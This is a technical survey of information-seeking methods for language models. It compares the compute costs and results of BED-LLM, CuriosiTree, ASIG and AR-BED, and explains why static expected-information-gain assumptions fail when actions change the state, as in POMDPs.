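Direct prompting takes one model call per question. Methods that calculate expected information gain (EIG) need dozens or hundreds, mostly to score questions that the program then discards. Developers can reduce the number of calls, or they can train a model to ask informative questions so that the calculation happens only during training.

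### Counting the calls

To choose each question, BED-LLM calculates the probability of each answer to every candidate question under every hypothesis. With its usual 15 candidates and 15 hypotheses, this takes 225 likelihood checks. Filtering the hypotheses takes more, because the program has to check each new one against all earlier answers. Before the eleventh question, 15 new hypotheses need up to 150 checks against the ten earlier answers, which brings the total to as many as 375. A hypothesis kept from the previous round needs only one check. The program also makes a few longer calls to write the hypotheses and questions. Each likelihood check takes little compute, because the program needs only the probabilities for a single token.

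Cooper and colleagues report that the number of model calls in CuriosiTree is proportional to the number of candidate actions, times the number of diagnoses, times the number of simulated results for each action and diagnosis pair. They used 20 candidate actions. With five diagnoses and one simulated result per pair, the program would make 100 calls to simulate results and up to 100 more to judge which diagnoses remain possible. The real number is somewhat lower because a reasoning step has no result to simulate. But a simulated reply or test result can be several sentences long, which takes much longer to generate than one token.

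How much computation Uncertainty of Thoughts needs depends mainly on how far ahead it looks. Suppose each prompt produces three questions and sorts the hypotheses for each. Every question has two possible answers, and each answer needs a new prompt, so each further round needs six times as many prompts as the one before.

| Simulated rounds | Prompts | Questions in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
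| 2 | 7 | 21 |
| 3 | 43 | 129 |
| 4 | 259 | 777 |

These are the sizes of full trees. A branch can stop early once it has only one hypothesis left, so a tree for five diseases is much smaller than one for 111 objects.

### Measured running times

Choudhury and colleagues timed their methods on all 100 targets in the Animals set, with Qwen2.5-72B as the questioner. The next table shows those times and the success rates.

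| Method | Time for 100 games | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 26 min | 45% |
| Chain of thought | 35 min | 51% |
| Model chooses from the candidates | 45 min | 61% |
| BED-LLM | 2 h 29 min | 95% |
| Even split | 2 h 31 min | 87% |
| Answer entropy only | 2 h 46 min | 85% |
| Unfiltered beliefs | 3 h 11 min | 46% |
| Answer sampled before target | 41 h 14 min | 68% |

BED-LLM took about 89 seconds per game, 5.6 times as long as direct prompting, which took about 16 seconds. Most of the extra time went on scoring, since letting the model choose from the candidates took only 45 minutes in total. Skipping the filter made the games slower because the questioner needed more questions to finish. The slowest version had to calculate the probability of each hypothesis's full name after every possible answer.

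Other researchers measured a much larger overhead. Hartmann and colleagues found that BED-LLM was 25 to 36 times slower than the unaided model. Kriz and colleagues report 2,376 seconds (about 40 minutes) per game. The three groups used different models and implementations, so the number of calls alone doesn't reliably predict the waiting time.

### Pruning, parallel calls and caching

Hu and colleagues found that pruning Uncertainty of Thoughts reduced its token use from about 9,200 to about 4,700 and lowered GPT-4's success rate by 4 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task. The pruned version still beat the adapted Tree of Thoughts and self-consistency, which used almost the same number of tokens as it did.

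Cooper and colleagues point out that many of CuriosiTree's calls can run in parallel. This shortens the wait if enough hardware is available, but it doesn't reduce the total computing or the bill. Using fewer hypotheses reduces both. Ten hypotheses would cut BED-LLM's 225 checks to 150, and in the one game where Choudhury and colleagues varied the number, ten were enough to rank the questions correctly.

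A program can also store answers and reuse them. BED-LLM leaves the earlier conversation out of the prompt when it checks a likelihood, so the probability that a penguin is a mammal is the same in every game and needs calculating only once. When Choudhury and colleagues included the conversation, the success rate was lower in 13 of 15 combinations of model and target set. But storing answers helps only when the same questions and hypotheses recur, which is unlikely if each hypothesis is a paragraph about someone's taste in films.

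### Training on information gain

A trained questioner can avoid the search. Researchers call this amortisation, because the computation used in training is spread over all later conversations. In an early version, *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) had a model generate several questions, ranked them by EIG assuming deterministic answers, and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked question in each pair. Hartmann and colleagues note that the pairs stay fixed while the model's questions change during training, so the model gets no feedback on the new questions it learns to ask.

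In July 2026, Hartmann and colleagues published their own method, Amortised Sequential Information Gathering (ASIG), which scores new questions throughout training. They used it to train two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, to play 20 Questions with 1,000 targets from 20 categories, such as fruit, rivers and musical instruments. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered the questions.

Training starts from a position partway through a game. The model writes eight different continuations, each up to three questions long, and the program gives each continuation a reward:

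R = EIG + (r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.81 r₃) / 2.71.

EIG is the expected information gain of the first question, in bits. The program calculates it as BED-LLM does, using 15 hypotheses and likelihoods from the model in training. The outcome rewards for the three questions are r₁, r₂ and r₃. A correct guess scores 5, and any other question scores −1. The program compares each reward with the average for the eight continuations, then adjusts the model to make the better continuations more likely and the worse ones less likely. This is a multi-turn form of group relative policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method for language models.

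Suppose one continuation opens with a question that has an EIG of 0.9 bits but doesn't find the target, so its reward is −0.1. Another opens with a question that has an EIG of 0.3 bits but finds the target on the third question, so its reward is 1.09. A correct guess within three questions always outweighs the difference in EIG, which can't exceed 1 bit. EIG therefore matters most early in the game, when none of the eight continuations is likely to find the target.

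The researchers left EIG out of the reward for the first 20 of 40 training passes because the untrained model rarely made specific guesses. They did not test how much of the final improvement came from EIG and how much from rewarding correct guesses.

### ASIG's success rate and cost

Hartmann and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 animals and 100 plants, two categories absent from the training games. The table gives average success rates in percent over five runs.

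| Model and category | Before training | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7B, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14B, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| 14B, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

ASIG more than doubled the smaller model's success rate but helped the larger one much less. It did better than BED-LLM on animals and worse on plants, although the difference on animals for the 7B model is smaller than the variation between runs. Averaged over the four rows, the success rate was 22.6% for ASIG and 22.4% for BED-LLM. ASIG ran as fast as the untrained model and took less than 4% of BED-LLM's running time.

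These success rates are not directly comparable with the 95% in the earlier table. Both tests used Qwen2.5-72B as the answerer, but Hartmann and colleagues used smaller models as questioners. They counted a game as won only if the questioner used a turn to name the target, whereas Choudhury and colleagues also counted guesses that they extracted from the questioner without using a turn.

One published game, in which the target was a honey bee, shows how training can change the questions. The untrained 14B model established that the animal was a land-dwelling herbivore that lived in groups, then used nearly all of its last fourteen questions on kinds of mammals, from deer to hippopotamuses. The trained model's first question was whether the animal was a mammal, and its eleventh identified the bee.

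There is little evidence that this skill carried over to medicine. In MediQ, a benchmark of simulated consultations, a model questions a patient before answering a multiple-choice question about the case. After training on 20 Questions, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the share of cases in which it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The 14B model's accuracy stayed almost the same, and it committed to wrong answers slightly more often. Even if the evaluation used all 1,412 cases in the benchmark, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is larger than either model's change in accuracy. Training did not measurably lower the models' scores on three general benchmarks.

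### Separating the scorer from the model in training

ASIG takes its hypotheses and likelihoods from the model it is training, so the model's mistakes affect its own reward. If the model never lists an insect, a question about wings may look much less useful than it is. AR-BED, which Kriz and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a different model as the scorer. GPT-5 provides the likelihoods for a fixed list of 200 animals, and the program updates the belief over that list with Bayes' rule. The model in training, a small model called Gemma-4-E4B, writes out its reasoning and then a question, and the EIG reward reinforces both. Neither GPT-5 nor the list is needed after training.

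The fixed list also makes caching easier. A training step took 47 seconds for AR-BED and 136 for ASIG. Once trained, AR-BED needed 39 seconds per game, while BED-LLM took 61 times as long. AR-BED solved more games than BED-LLM and ASIG on animals, plants and countries, and about as many as ASIG on celebrities when ASIG's model could also reason. But Kriz and colleagues tested ASIG without its reward for correct guesses, to isolate the effect of EIG, so they did not compare AR-BED with full ASIG.

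The reasoning helped only after training. The untrained model solved fewer games in all four categories when Kriz and colleagues let it reason before each question. When they trained the model to ask questions without reasoning, it improved on animals but did worse than the untrained model on plants.

Averaging the reward over possible answers also mattered. If the reward were instead the information provided by the actual answer, then with eight equally likely animals, the reward for "Does it bark?" would be 3 bits if the target was the dog and 0.19 bits otherwise. The expected gain is 0.54 bits whichever animal is the target, so the reward doesn't depend on luck. Training on the expected gain raised the success rate on animals from 34.0% to 43.3% but lowered the rate on celebrities from 23.3% to 17.3%.

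The reward can also cover later questions. Kriz and colleagues tested this on an artificial task that gives a clearer test of lookahead than ordinary 20 Questions. The task has 32 diseases and three groups of eight tests, and only one group works for a given patient. One further test reveals which group works but gives no information about the disease. A model trained to maximise the next answer's EIG preferred the disease tests, while a model trained on two steps learned to find the working group first. After five tests, the correct disease could be identified in 75.0% of cases with the two-step model and 30.2% with the one-step model. These figures come from one training run for each model. In ordinary 20 Questions, training on two or three steps added less than 0.02 bits per question.

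Kriz and colleagues name two main limits. They trained the model to look only a few questions ahead, and the results depend heavily on which hypotheses the list includes. In one experiment, they trained the model with a list of 100 mammals, then tested it on animals of all kinds. "Is it a mammal?" had earned no reward during training because the answer was always yes. The model solved 16.7% of the animal games, compared with 41.3% after training with a varied list of the same size. It did worse even on mammals. AR-BED also had some help in the main animal results, because the test targets were on the list of 200 used to calculate the reward, although they were never targets in training.

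On MediQ, AR-BED raised accuracy from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology (a gain of four patients out of 95) and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties outside the training data (five out of 92). The model tested was trained on guessing games about diseases and was separate from the one trained on animals. GPT-5 made every final diagnosis, so the test measured the quality of the trained model's questions, not its ability to use the answers.

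### When training stalls

Rewarding only the final result can leave a model poor at both asking questions and using the answers. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this information self-locking. If a model asks a good question but ignores the answer, it still gets the final result wrong, so training doesn't reinforce the question. If it then asks fewer good questions, it gets fewer useful answers for learning how to update its beliefs.

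They found this pattern in MediQ and in a task where the model had to infer a user's preferences. Rewards rose during training, but the questions did not become more informative. In MediQ, the model became more accurate but relied less on the patient's replies. When the researchers replaced every reply with "Unknown", accuracy fell from 41.25% to 30.50% before training, but only from 61.00% to 55.50% after training.

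In another test, the researchers kept the questions fixed but gave the answers to a better belief updater, either a set of rules or a stronger model. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with the final reward, so the model's poor updating had been hiding the value of good questions. Zou and colleagues also prove, under several assumptions, that when a model is weak at both asking questions and updating beliefs, each training step can improve these skills only in proportion to their current levels, so escaping this state can take many steps.

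Their remedy labels each question by whether it drew out new information, and each belief update by whether it raised the model's confidence in the correct answer. Training then shifts credit within a conversation from the bad steps to the good ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the success rate on MediQ from 50.5% to 61.3%, and on one preference task from 18.3% to 80.3%. Flipping 10% of the labels at random reduced the second result to 40.0%, but flipping 20% reduced it only to 65.0%, so training runs seem to vary a lot.

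Zou and colleagues studied rewards for final results, not EIG rewards. An EIG reward should break part of the cycle, because it credits a good question even if the model then fails to use the answer. ASIG is more exposed to the cycle than AR-BED, because it calculates that credit from the beliefs of the model being trained. But EIG rewards only the choice of question, so a model trained on it alone could still be poor at using the answers.

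### Which approach suits which task

Calculating EIG during the conversation suits tasks that change often. The program can build a new list of hypotheses for each user, whereas a trained model may carry over patterns from its training data, as the one trained on mammals did. Calculating EIG is also the practical choice for closed models, whose parameters outsiders can't change directly, especially with Uncertainty of Thoughts or CuriosiTree, which need only the text the model produces.

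Training suits a service that handles many conversations of one kind, such as fault reports for a single product. AR-BED's 250 training steps took about 3.3 hours, and each game was then 39 minutes faster than with BED-LLM, so about five games recovered the training time. If each game saved only 73 seconds, the overhead that Choudhury and colleagues measured, it would take about 160 games. Both estimates are rough because the models and hardware differed, and neither includes the price of using GPT-5 or the work of preparing the training data. A company with thousands of similar conversations would easily recover the training time, but someone diagnosing one unusual fault would not.

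## Where do these methods assume that asking leaves the world unchanged?

Programs that calculate expected information gain (EIG) during a conversation, and models that learn from it in training, usually assume that the model can ask and act without changing what it is trying to learn. This is reasonable when the model is guessing an animal that somebody has in mind, but much less so when it can restart a server or start a patient on antibiotics.

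"Static" can refer to three assumptions. The first is that the target is fixed, so an answerer who chose a penguin keeps it for the whole game. The second is that answers are history-free, so they depend only on the target and the current question, not on the questioner's earlier questions or actions. The third is that the rules are fixed, so the same action has the same chance of each result on every turn.

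These assumptions can fail separately. In one test for diabetes, the patient drinks a sugar solution that raises their blood sugar for a couple of hours. Another blood sugar test during that time may give a high reading even in a healthy person. The target, whether the patient has diabetes, is the same, but the second result depends on the first test. If the laboratory then switches to an instrument that gives higher readings, the rules relating readings to diabetes have changed too.

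Together, the three assumptions let a program multiply the likelihoods of separate answers:

P(y₁, …, y_T | θ, x₁, …, x_T) = P(y₁ | θ, x₁) × … × P(y_T | θ, x_T).

The target θ is the same in every factor, no factor includes an earlier question or answer, and the function P stays the same from turn to turn. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, a program that updates by this formula would reach the same belief whatever order the question-answer pairs came in. This is harmless in the animal game, but order matters when diagnosing a server. If the server was down before a restart and up afterwards, the restart probably fixed it, while the reverse order suggests that the restart broke it.

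EIG itself also assumes a fixed target. Choudhury and colleagues define it on the condition that the current belief about the target does not depend on which question the program asks. A fall in entropy measures learning only if the entropies before and after the answer concern the same thing. Erasing a disk removes all doubt about what is on it, but nobody learns what was there before. Changing the target can also raise entropy, which an ordinary question can't do on average. Someone who knows the top card of a pack and then shuffles the pack goes from 0 bits of uncertainty about the top card to 5.7 bits.

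### Uncertainty of Thoughts keeps a shrinking list

Hu and colleagues define their task as finding a single true option. In the closed-set version, an answer can remove hypotheses from the list but never restore them. If a patient has no fever at the second question but develops one by the fifth, the diseases that the earlier answer removed stay off the list.

In the formula for sorting hypotheses, the model receives the conversation as well as the remaining hypotheses, so earlier events could in principle affect which group it puts each hypothesis in. However, the published prompts only tell the model to sort by the current question, and both groups still come from the hypotheses left by earlier answers.

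In the open-set version, the model generates a new list of hypotheses after every answer, so a discarded hypothesis can return. A capable model's new list might reflect that a restart earlier in the conversation changed the situation, but the method includes no instruction to account for such changes and no check that the model has done so.

The troubleshooting test leaves out actions that change the device. Its conversations come from FloDial, a dataset based on repair flowcharts. *FloCA* (2026), which uses the same dataset, describes the goal of such conversations as guiding the user step by step through the decisions and operations on the correct path of the flowchart. Hu and colleagues kept only the final boxes of the paths, which describe faults and their solutions. From these they identified 153 faults with matching conversations and had GPT-4 name each fault.

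The questioner only has to name the fault. In one published example, it asks a customer whether brake fluid is leaking, whether the brake pads are worn and whether the pedal feels spongy, then suggests a brake fluid overflow. The customer never removes any fluid or tries the brakes again. The success rates for troubleshooting therefore measure how well the method identifies faults, without testing any repairs.

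### BED-LLM uses one likelihood throughout

BED-LLM writes new hypotheses on every turn, but it tests each one against all the earlier answers as if the answerer had just given them. This assumes that the target stays the same, because an answer from the second turn still counts as evidence on the ninth. It also assumes that answers don't depend on earlier questions and answers, because the model estimates each likelihood from only one hypothesis and one question. Finally, it assumes that the rules for answering don't change, because the same model supplies the likelihoods throughout.

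Choudhury and colleagues deliberately leave the conversation out of the likelihood. They argue that for many problems, the target is enough to predict an answer, and including the conversation might affect the model in unwanted ways. If the target is a penguin, knowing that the questioner has already asked about feathers doesn't help the model predict whether the animal can fly.

They make an exception when the target does not capture all the relevant information from earlier answers, in which case the likelihood should include the conversation. Their examples are a target that is only a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether to reject a scientific hypothesis, and one that is the answer to some other question.

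The earlier puzzle about a hall light, whose state depends on whether two switches match, shows why this exception matters. Once the questioner has learned that the upstairs switch is up, asking about the downstairs switch would settle whether the light is on, so the question should gain 1 bit. But without the conversation, the model is given only that the light is on, or that it is off, and in both cases the downstairs switch is equally likely to be up or down. The program therefore calculates a gain of zero, and if it asked anyway, the answer would leave its belief unchanged. No switch has moved, which shows that answers can depend on the history even when asking has no effect on the world.

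### What the fixed-likelihood test measured

Choudhury and colleagues tested their choice by running BED-LLM on 20 Questions with and without the conversation in the likelihood, using five models and three sets of 100 targets. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the models.

| Targets | Conversation left out | Conversation included |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Celebrities | 71.0 | 63.2 |
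| Things | 51.2 | 47.8 |

The text describes the results as consistently worse when the conversation is included, but two of the 15 comparisons go the other way. On Animals, including the conversation raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 63% to 67% and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 79% to 80%. Both differences could easily be due to chance, as could most of the differences in the other direction. The largest difference, Qwen2.5-72B's fall from 84% to 70% on Celebrities, is the only one more than twice its standard error, if the two sets of games are treated as independent. The overall pattern is still fairly convincing, with success rates averaging 4.5 percentage points higher when the conversation is left out.

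However, the test could hardly have favoured including the conversation, because the answerer knew the target and saw each question without any earlier questions or answers. Once the target was known, nothing in the conversation could improve a prediction of the next answer. The experiment shows that irrelevant text can make a model's likelihoods worse, but it doesn't test what happens when earlier questions or actions affect the answers.

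### CuriosiTree's notation allows more than its tests use

In CuriosiTree, Cooper and colleagues describe a patient by a complete clinical state, which determines the diagnosis. The clinician sees only part of this state at first, and each action can reveal more of it. Neither the state nor the diagnosis changes with time in their notation, so the method also assumes a fixed target.

Its notation is less strict about the history, because the environment, which produces the results of actions, is a function of the whole sequence of earlier observations and actions. A test result could therefore depend on an earlier test, as in the blood sugar example. The available actions can also change over time. Cooper and colleagues mention a patient who becomes eligible for an MRI scan only after a preliminary assessment.

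Their experiments don't use this freedom when generating results. The simulated patient's prompt contains the true disease and the current question, and the simulated laboratory's prompt contains the disease and the current test, but neither includes what happened before. The simulations that CuriosiTree uses to score questions and tests work the same way, except that they use a possible diagnosis instead of the true one.

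The simulation departs even from the fixed clinical state in the formal description, because its prompt says that the patient may have some but not all symptoms of the disease without recording which ones. Each reply comes from a new prompt, so a simulated patient with lupus could report a rash and deny it three questions later. A real patient's symptoms usually persist from one question to the next, so even a doctor who knows the diagnosis can use one answer to predict another. For example, someone with lupus who has just denied having a rash will probably also say that their skin looks normal.

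In CuriosiTree, the model writes new diagnoses on every turn using the whole conversation, so a diagnosis that an earlier answer seemed to rule out can return. Cooper and colleagues also let the model judge how reliable contradictory information is. But two reports can contradict each other because one is wrong or because something changed in between, and the method does not distinguish these cases. This distinction mattered little in their experiments, because none of the available actions could treat the disease.

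Zou and colleagues, who studied why training can stall, define actions more broadly, to include "executing an operation". An operation can change its surroundings, but they assume deterministic feedback and measure the model's progress by the probability it gives to a single true state.

### The server that a restart repaired

Suppose a server has stopped responding, either because its cache (a store of temporary data) is full or because one of its settings is wrong. The two causes are equally likely. A restart clears a full cache 90% of the time, which gets the server working again, but it never corrects a wrong setting.

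A program could treat the restart as the question "Does the server work after a restart?" The likelihood of "yes" is 0.9 if the cache is full and 0 if a setting is wrong, so the EIG is 0.76 bits. The restart therefore looks like a very good question, and it might also fix the server.

The program restarts the server, which fixes the fault. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of a full cache from 50% to 100%. This correctly explains the original fault, but the restart worked by clearing the cache, so the cache is no longer full.

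Before closing the case, the program asks, "Is the cache full?" to check the repair. This check is sensible, although its expected information gain is zero because the program already assigns probability 1 to "yes". The answer is "no". The only remaining hypothesis gives that answer a likelihood of zero, so the program deletes the hypothesis and has none left.

| Moment | Probability that a full cache caused the fault | Probability that the cache is full now | Static program's belief in "full cache" |
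|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restart | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After the restart works | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| After the answer "no" | 100% | 0% | No hypotheses left |

The program was right about the original cause but wrong about the present state, because it used one hypothesis for both and the restart made them differ. If the restart had failed, the two would still have been the same, and the program would have correctly given the bad setting a probability of 91% and the full cache 9%. The static belief is therefore wrong exactly when the repair works.

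BED-LLM rewrites the list of hypotheses, which could make the mistake harder to notice. Every new hypothesis would have to fit both answers, that a restart fixed the server and that the cache is not full. A memory leak, in which a program gradually uses up the computer's memory, fits both. BED-LLM could therefore replace the correct diagnosis with a wrong one that looks consistent.

A soft update does not solve the problem either. With the corrected form of CA-BED's smoothing, the successful restart raises the probability of a full cache from 50% to 84%. The answer "no" then lowers it to 48%, which makes the bad setting the more likely explanation at 52%, although a restart could not have fixed a bad setting. The program has treated a real change as evidence that one of its two observations was wrong.

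In this example, the program could easily keep the correct diagnosis. It could define the target as the original cause and ask, "Was the cache full when the server stopped responding?" Or it could follow Choudhury and colleagues' exception and include the conversation in the likelihood. Given that a full cache caused the fault and a restart then fixed it, the model should predict that the cache is not full now, so the answer "no" would not weaken the diagnosis.

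Restarting the server breaks a different assumption depending on what the program is trying to identify. The original cause stays fixed, although answers about the cache depend on whether someone has restarted the server. But if the program is trying to identify the server's present state, the restart changes the target itself. A program that has to decide what to do next needs to know the present state, so it must update its belief for the effect of each action as well as for what it observes afterwards.

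### When the rules differ from the model's expectations

The restart example also assumed that the program had the right figure for how often a restart clears the cache. Suppose a software update makes the server save its cache to disk, so that a restart clears it only 10% of the time. If the restart doesn't fix the problem, a program using the old figure will put the probability of a bad setting at 91%. The correct probability is now 53%, and a technician who trusted the program could spend hours looking for a bad setting that doesn't exist.

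Even if the rules never change, likelihoods taken from a language model can also be wrong. The model learned how servers, patients and film fans usually behave, and a particular server, patient or fan may behave differently.

Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, tested how much such a mismatch can matter. In one task, a language model had to move a simulated robot arm to a target position while avoiding obstacles. In the altered version, the simulator shifted every commanded position by the same amount, as a badly calibrated controller would. Two versions of an existing planning method called LLM3, each run with Gemini Flash 2.0 and GPT-4o, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time with normal controls. With the shifted controls they succeeded only 2% to 12% of the time, even though they could see the results of their earlier attempts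 and revise their plans.

A second task reversed a mobile robot's controls, so that the command to go left moved it right. The same planners' success rates fell from 80–100% to 4–8%. These planners did not choose actions by EIG, so the results do not measure how much performance BED-LLM or CuriosiTree would lose under similar conditions. They do show that language models do not reliably infer from feedback on failed attempts that the rules are different.

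In both tasks, the altered rules stayed the same throughout, so a planner had to discover them only once. *EvoBelief* (2026) considers a harder setting, where the rules may differ from what the model learned in training and may also change while the model is in use. Its system stores its beliefs about the current situation separately from what it has learned about how the environment responds to actions. It resets those beliefs for each task but keeps what it has learned about the environment.

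### Where the assumption is safe

Assuming that questions don't change the target is harmless when the target is a fixed secret, such as an animal someone has written down, or a fact about the past, such as who committed a murder. In the Battleship study, shots affected the score, but the ships never moved. Searching a read-only database can't alter its records, so the assumption is also safe there as long as nobody else edits them.

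*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) distinguishes epistemic actions, which improve the evidence for a later choice, from pragmatic actions, which directly advance the task, a distinction Kirsh and Maglio introduced in 1994. In the paper's example, turning a whole Rubik's Cube in one's hands reveals another side without changing the puzzle, while twisting one layer changes it.

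The restart both repaired the server and revealed what had been wrong. A program therefore has to consider an action's effects, not just its purpose, to tell whether the static assumption is safe. Choudhury and colleagues say that BED-LLM's queries could also be document searches or calls to external functions, but a function that changes a customer's address would violate the assumption, unlike one that only looks it up.

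The same applies to shell commands. Listing the files in a folder normally leaves them unchanged, while deleting one changes every later listing. Many commands are harder to classify. If a model runs an installation script to see whether it works, and the script stops halfway, some files will already be in place. A second attempt may then fail because those files exist, which gives little evidence about why the first attempt failed.

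Treatments can cause the same mistake as the restart. If a patient with a bacterial infection recovers after taking antibiotics, the recovery supports the original diagnosis, but a program that still classifies the patient as infected may recommend more antibiotics. A painkiller can cause a different mistake, because it changes the patient's answer to "How much does it hurt?" without healing a broken bone.

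Questions can also change the person who answers them. Someone who has never thought about documentaries may become interested in them after a few questions about what makes a good one. This changes their taste, which is the target. Another person's taste may stay the same, but after saying they dislike violent films, they may hesitate to admit they enjoy a particular one, so their answer depends on the history. BED-LLM's film test could not detect either effect, because each simulated user had a fixed written profile and saw one question at a time.

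Liu and colleagues warn that probing a person, a group or another AI agent may change the behaviour the probe is meant to reveal. They conclude that the resulting evidence must be interpreted together with the conditions that produced it. For BED-LLM, this would mean making the likelihood depend on the conversation again.

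## What does choosing an action require when each action changes the state?

An agent that must track the effects of its own actions faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The world is in a hidden state s. On each turn the agent takes an action a, which may change the state, and the new state is s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The agent then receives an observation o that partly reveals s′ and has probability O(o | s′, a). Each action also earns a reward that depends on the state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. 20 Questions is a special case in which no action changes the state.

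### Predict the change, then apply the observation

The agent updates its belief b in two steps. It first works out where its action has probably taken the world:

b̄(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over the old states. It then multiplies each b̄(s′) by O(o | s′, a), the likelihood of what it observed, and divides the results by their sum. If the action changes nothing, b̄ equals b and only Bayes' rule remains.

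Suppose a doctor estimates an 80% chance that a patient has an infection and prescribes a drug that clears three in four infections. A later test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient is infected. The table shows the probability that the patient is infected now, with and without the prediction step.

| Moment | With prediction | Without prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drug | 80% | 80% |
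| After the drug, before the test | 20% | 80% |
| After a negative test | 3% | 31% |
| After a positive test | 69% | 97% |

Unlike Bayes' rule alone, the prediction step can also restore a disease that an earlier answer ruled out, because a patient who was healthy last week can catch it this week.

The step is easy to forget. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its algorithm accidentally left it out, which gave wrong beliefs whenever an action could change the state.

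### Wiping a machine

Suppose a computer has one of four equally likely software faults, so the entropy of its state is 2 bits. Reading the error log would narrow the faults to two, a gain of 1 bit. Wiping the computer and reinstalling its software would leave it in a known working state whatever the fault was, so the entropy would fall to zero. An agent that always chose the largest fall in entropy would wipe the computer. It would learn nothing about the fault and would destroy the log that could have helped identify it.

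The fall in entropy has two parts, which match the two steps of the update:

H(b) − E[H(b′)] = [H(b) − H(b̄)] + [H(b̄) − E[H(b′)]],

where b′ is the belief after the observation. The first bracket is the change in uncertainty that the action itself causes. It is 2 bits for wiping the machine and negative for shuffling a pack of cards. The second bracket is the information that the observation gives about the new state. It is never negative, and for wiping it is zero because there is nothing left to find out.

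Counting only the second bracket stops the agent from counting its control over the state as knowledge, but it doesn't make the agent investigate the fault. If the agent installed one of four software versions at random and then read the version number off the screen, the second bracket would be 2 bits, all of them about the new software rather than the fault.

### The present state, the original cause and the lasting rules

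The agent therefore has to specify what the information should be about. The next table adds an experiment on a spare computer whose cache is known to be full. The agent restarts this computer to learn whether restarts clear the cache on this kind of machine, and it assigns equal probability to "always" and "never". All values are in bits.

| Action | Fall in entropy of the faulty machine's state | Information about the original fault | Information about how restarts work |
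|---|---|---|---|
| Read the error log | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wipe and reinstall | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Install a random version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart the spare machine | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Installing a random version scores zero in the first column because it replaces four equally likely faults with four equally likely versions. Reading the version number afterwards would bring the total reduction in uncertainty to 2 bits, the same as for wiping.

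An operator who only needs the service back wants to know the machine's present state, and may be right to wipe the machine even though this won't explain the failure. Someone investigating a break-in, or trying to stop a fault from recurring, wants to know the original cause. That cause doesn't change, so ordinary expected information gain (EIG) still applies to it, provided the likelihoods account for earlier actions, such as a restart. An agent that will look after hundreds of similar machines also wants to learn the lasting rules, because it can use them on every later job.

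### Weighing information against reward and harm

In a POMDP, information has no value of its own. The value of a belief is the total reward that the best plan can expect from it:

V(b) = max [ r(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ].

The maximum is over actions, r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An observation adds value only through V(b′), by letting the agent choose better actions later.

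This formula assumes that the agent knows T and O. If it doesn't, it can treat the unknown rules as part of the hidden state, hold a belief about them, and plan for the highest expected reward as before. This approach, called Bayes-adaptive planning, gives the agent a reason to experiment without a separate bonus for curiosity.

Suppose a known repair earns 6 points per server. A new patch earns 10 points if it works and nothing if it fails, and it is equally likely to work on 90% of servers or on 10%. Its expected value on the first server is 5 points, so an agent with one server should use the known repair. With ten servers, the agent should try the patch first. It has a 50% chance of working on the first server, and if it does, its expected value on the next server rises to 8.2 points. If it fails, the agent goes back to the known repair. Even if the agent never reconsiders after that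 first trial, this plan earns 68.9 points on average, compared with 60 for using the known repair on all ten.

If a failed patch also destroyed data worth 100 points, even a patch known to be good would lose 1 point per server on average, so no result of the trial could justify using it again. The trial would lose 45 points on average. Yet the trial's EIG about the patch is 0.53 bits whether one server remains or ten, and whether or not failure destroys data.

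Planning can avoid irreversible harm only if the reward and the predicted effects include it. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that if the reward leaves out something the operator cares about, the guarantee of optimality is "technically intact but practically vacuous". Exact planning is also rarely feasible. They cite results that it is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, which makes a fast general method very unlikely, and undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. If the rules are unknown, the belief must cover them too, which makes it even larger.

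### Why predictions alone do not measure learning about the rules

Measuring how much each observation improves a sequence model's predictions of what comes next takes less computation, but it doesn't always give the information gained about the rules. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* for environments where the next state depends partly on chance and partly on the current state. No score calculated from a finite number of such predictions equals the information gain in every such environment, even if the model is a perfect Bayesian predictor.

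The difficulty is that an observation can improve predictions by revealing where the agent is. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in any of four rooms arranged in a ring, and always moves to one of the two neighbouring rooms at random. If the robot already knows these rules, seeing the current room reduces its uncertainty about the next one from 2 bits to 1 but teaches it nothing about the rules.

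The problem disappears when the result of an action depends on the rules but not on the current state, as in Bayesian experimental design. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that one of their scores then approaches the true information gain as the sequence grows. Their impossibility proof also doesn't cover programs that list possible rules and get a prediction under each, as BED-LLM does with its hypotheses.

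### An exact filter outside the model

In the Belief-State Engine, a program separate from the language model runs the two-step update with probabilities that the developer supplies. The model receives only the resulting belief, never the history of actions and observations. The engine models state change, but it doesn't calculate EIG. The system prompt contains an instruction to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward.

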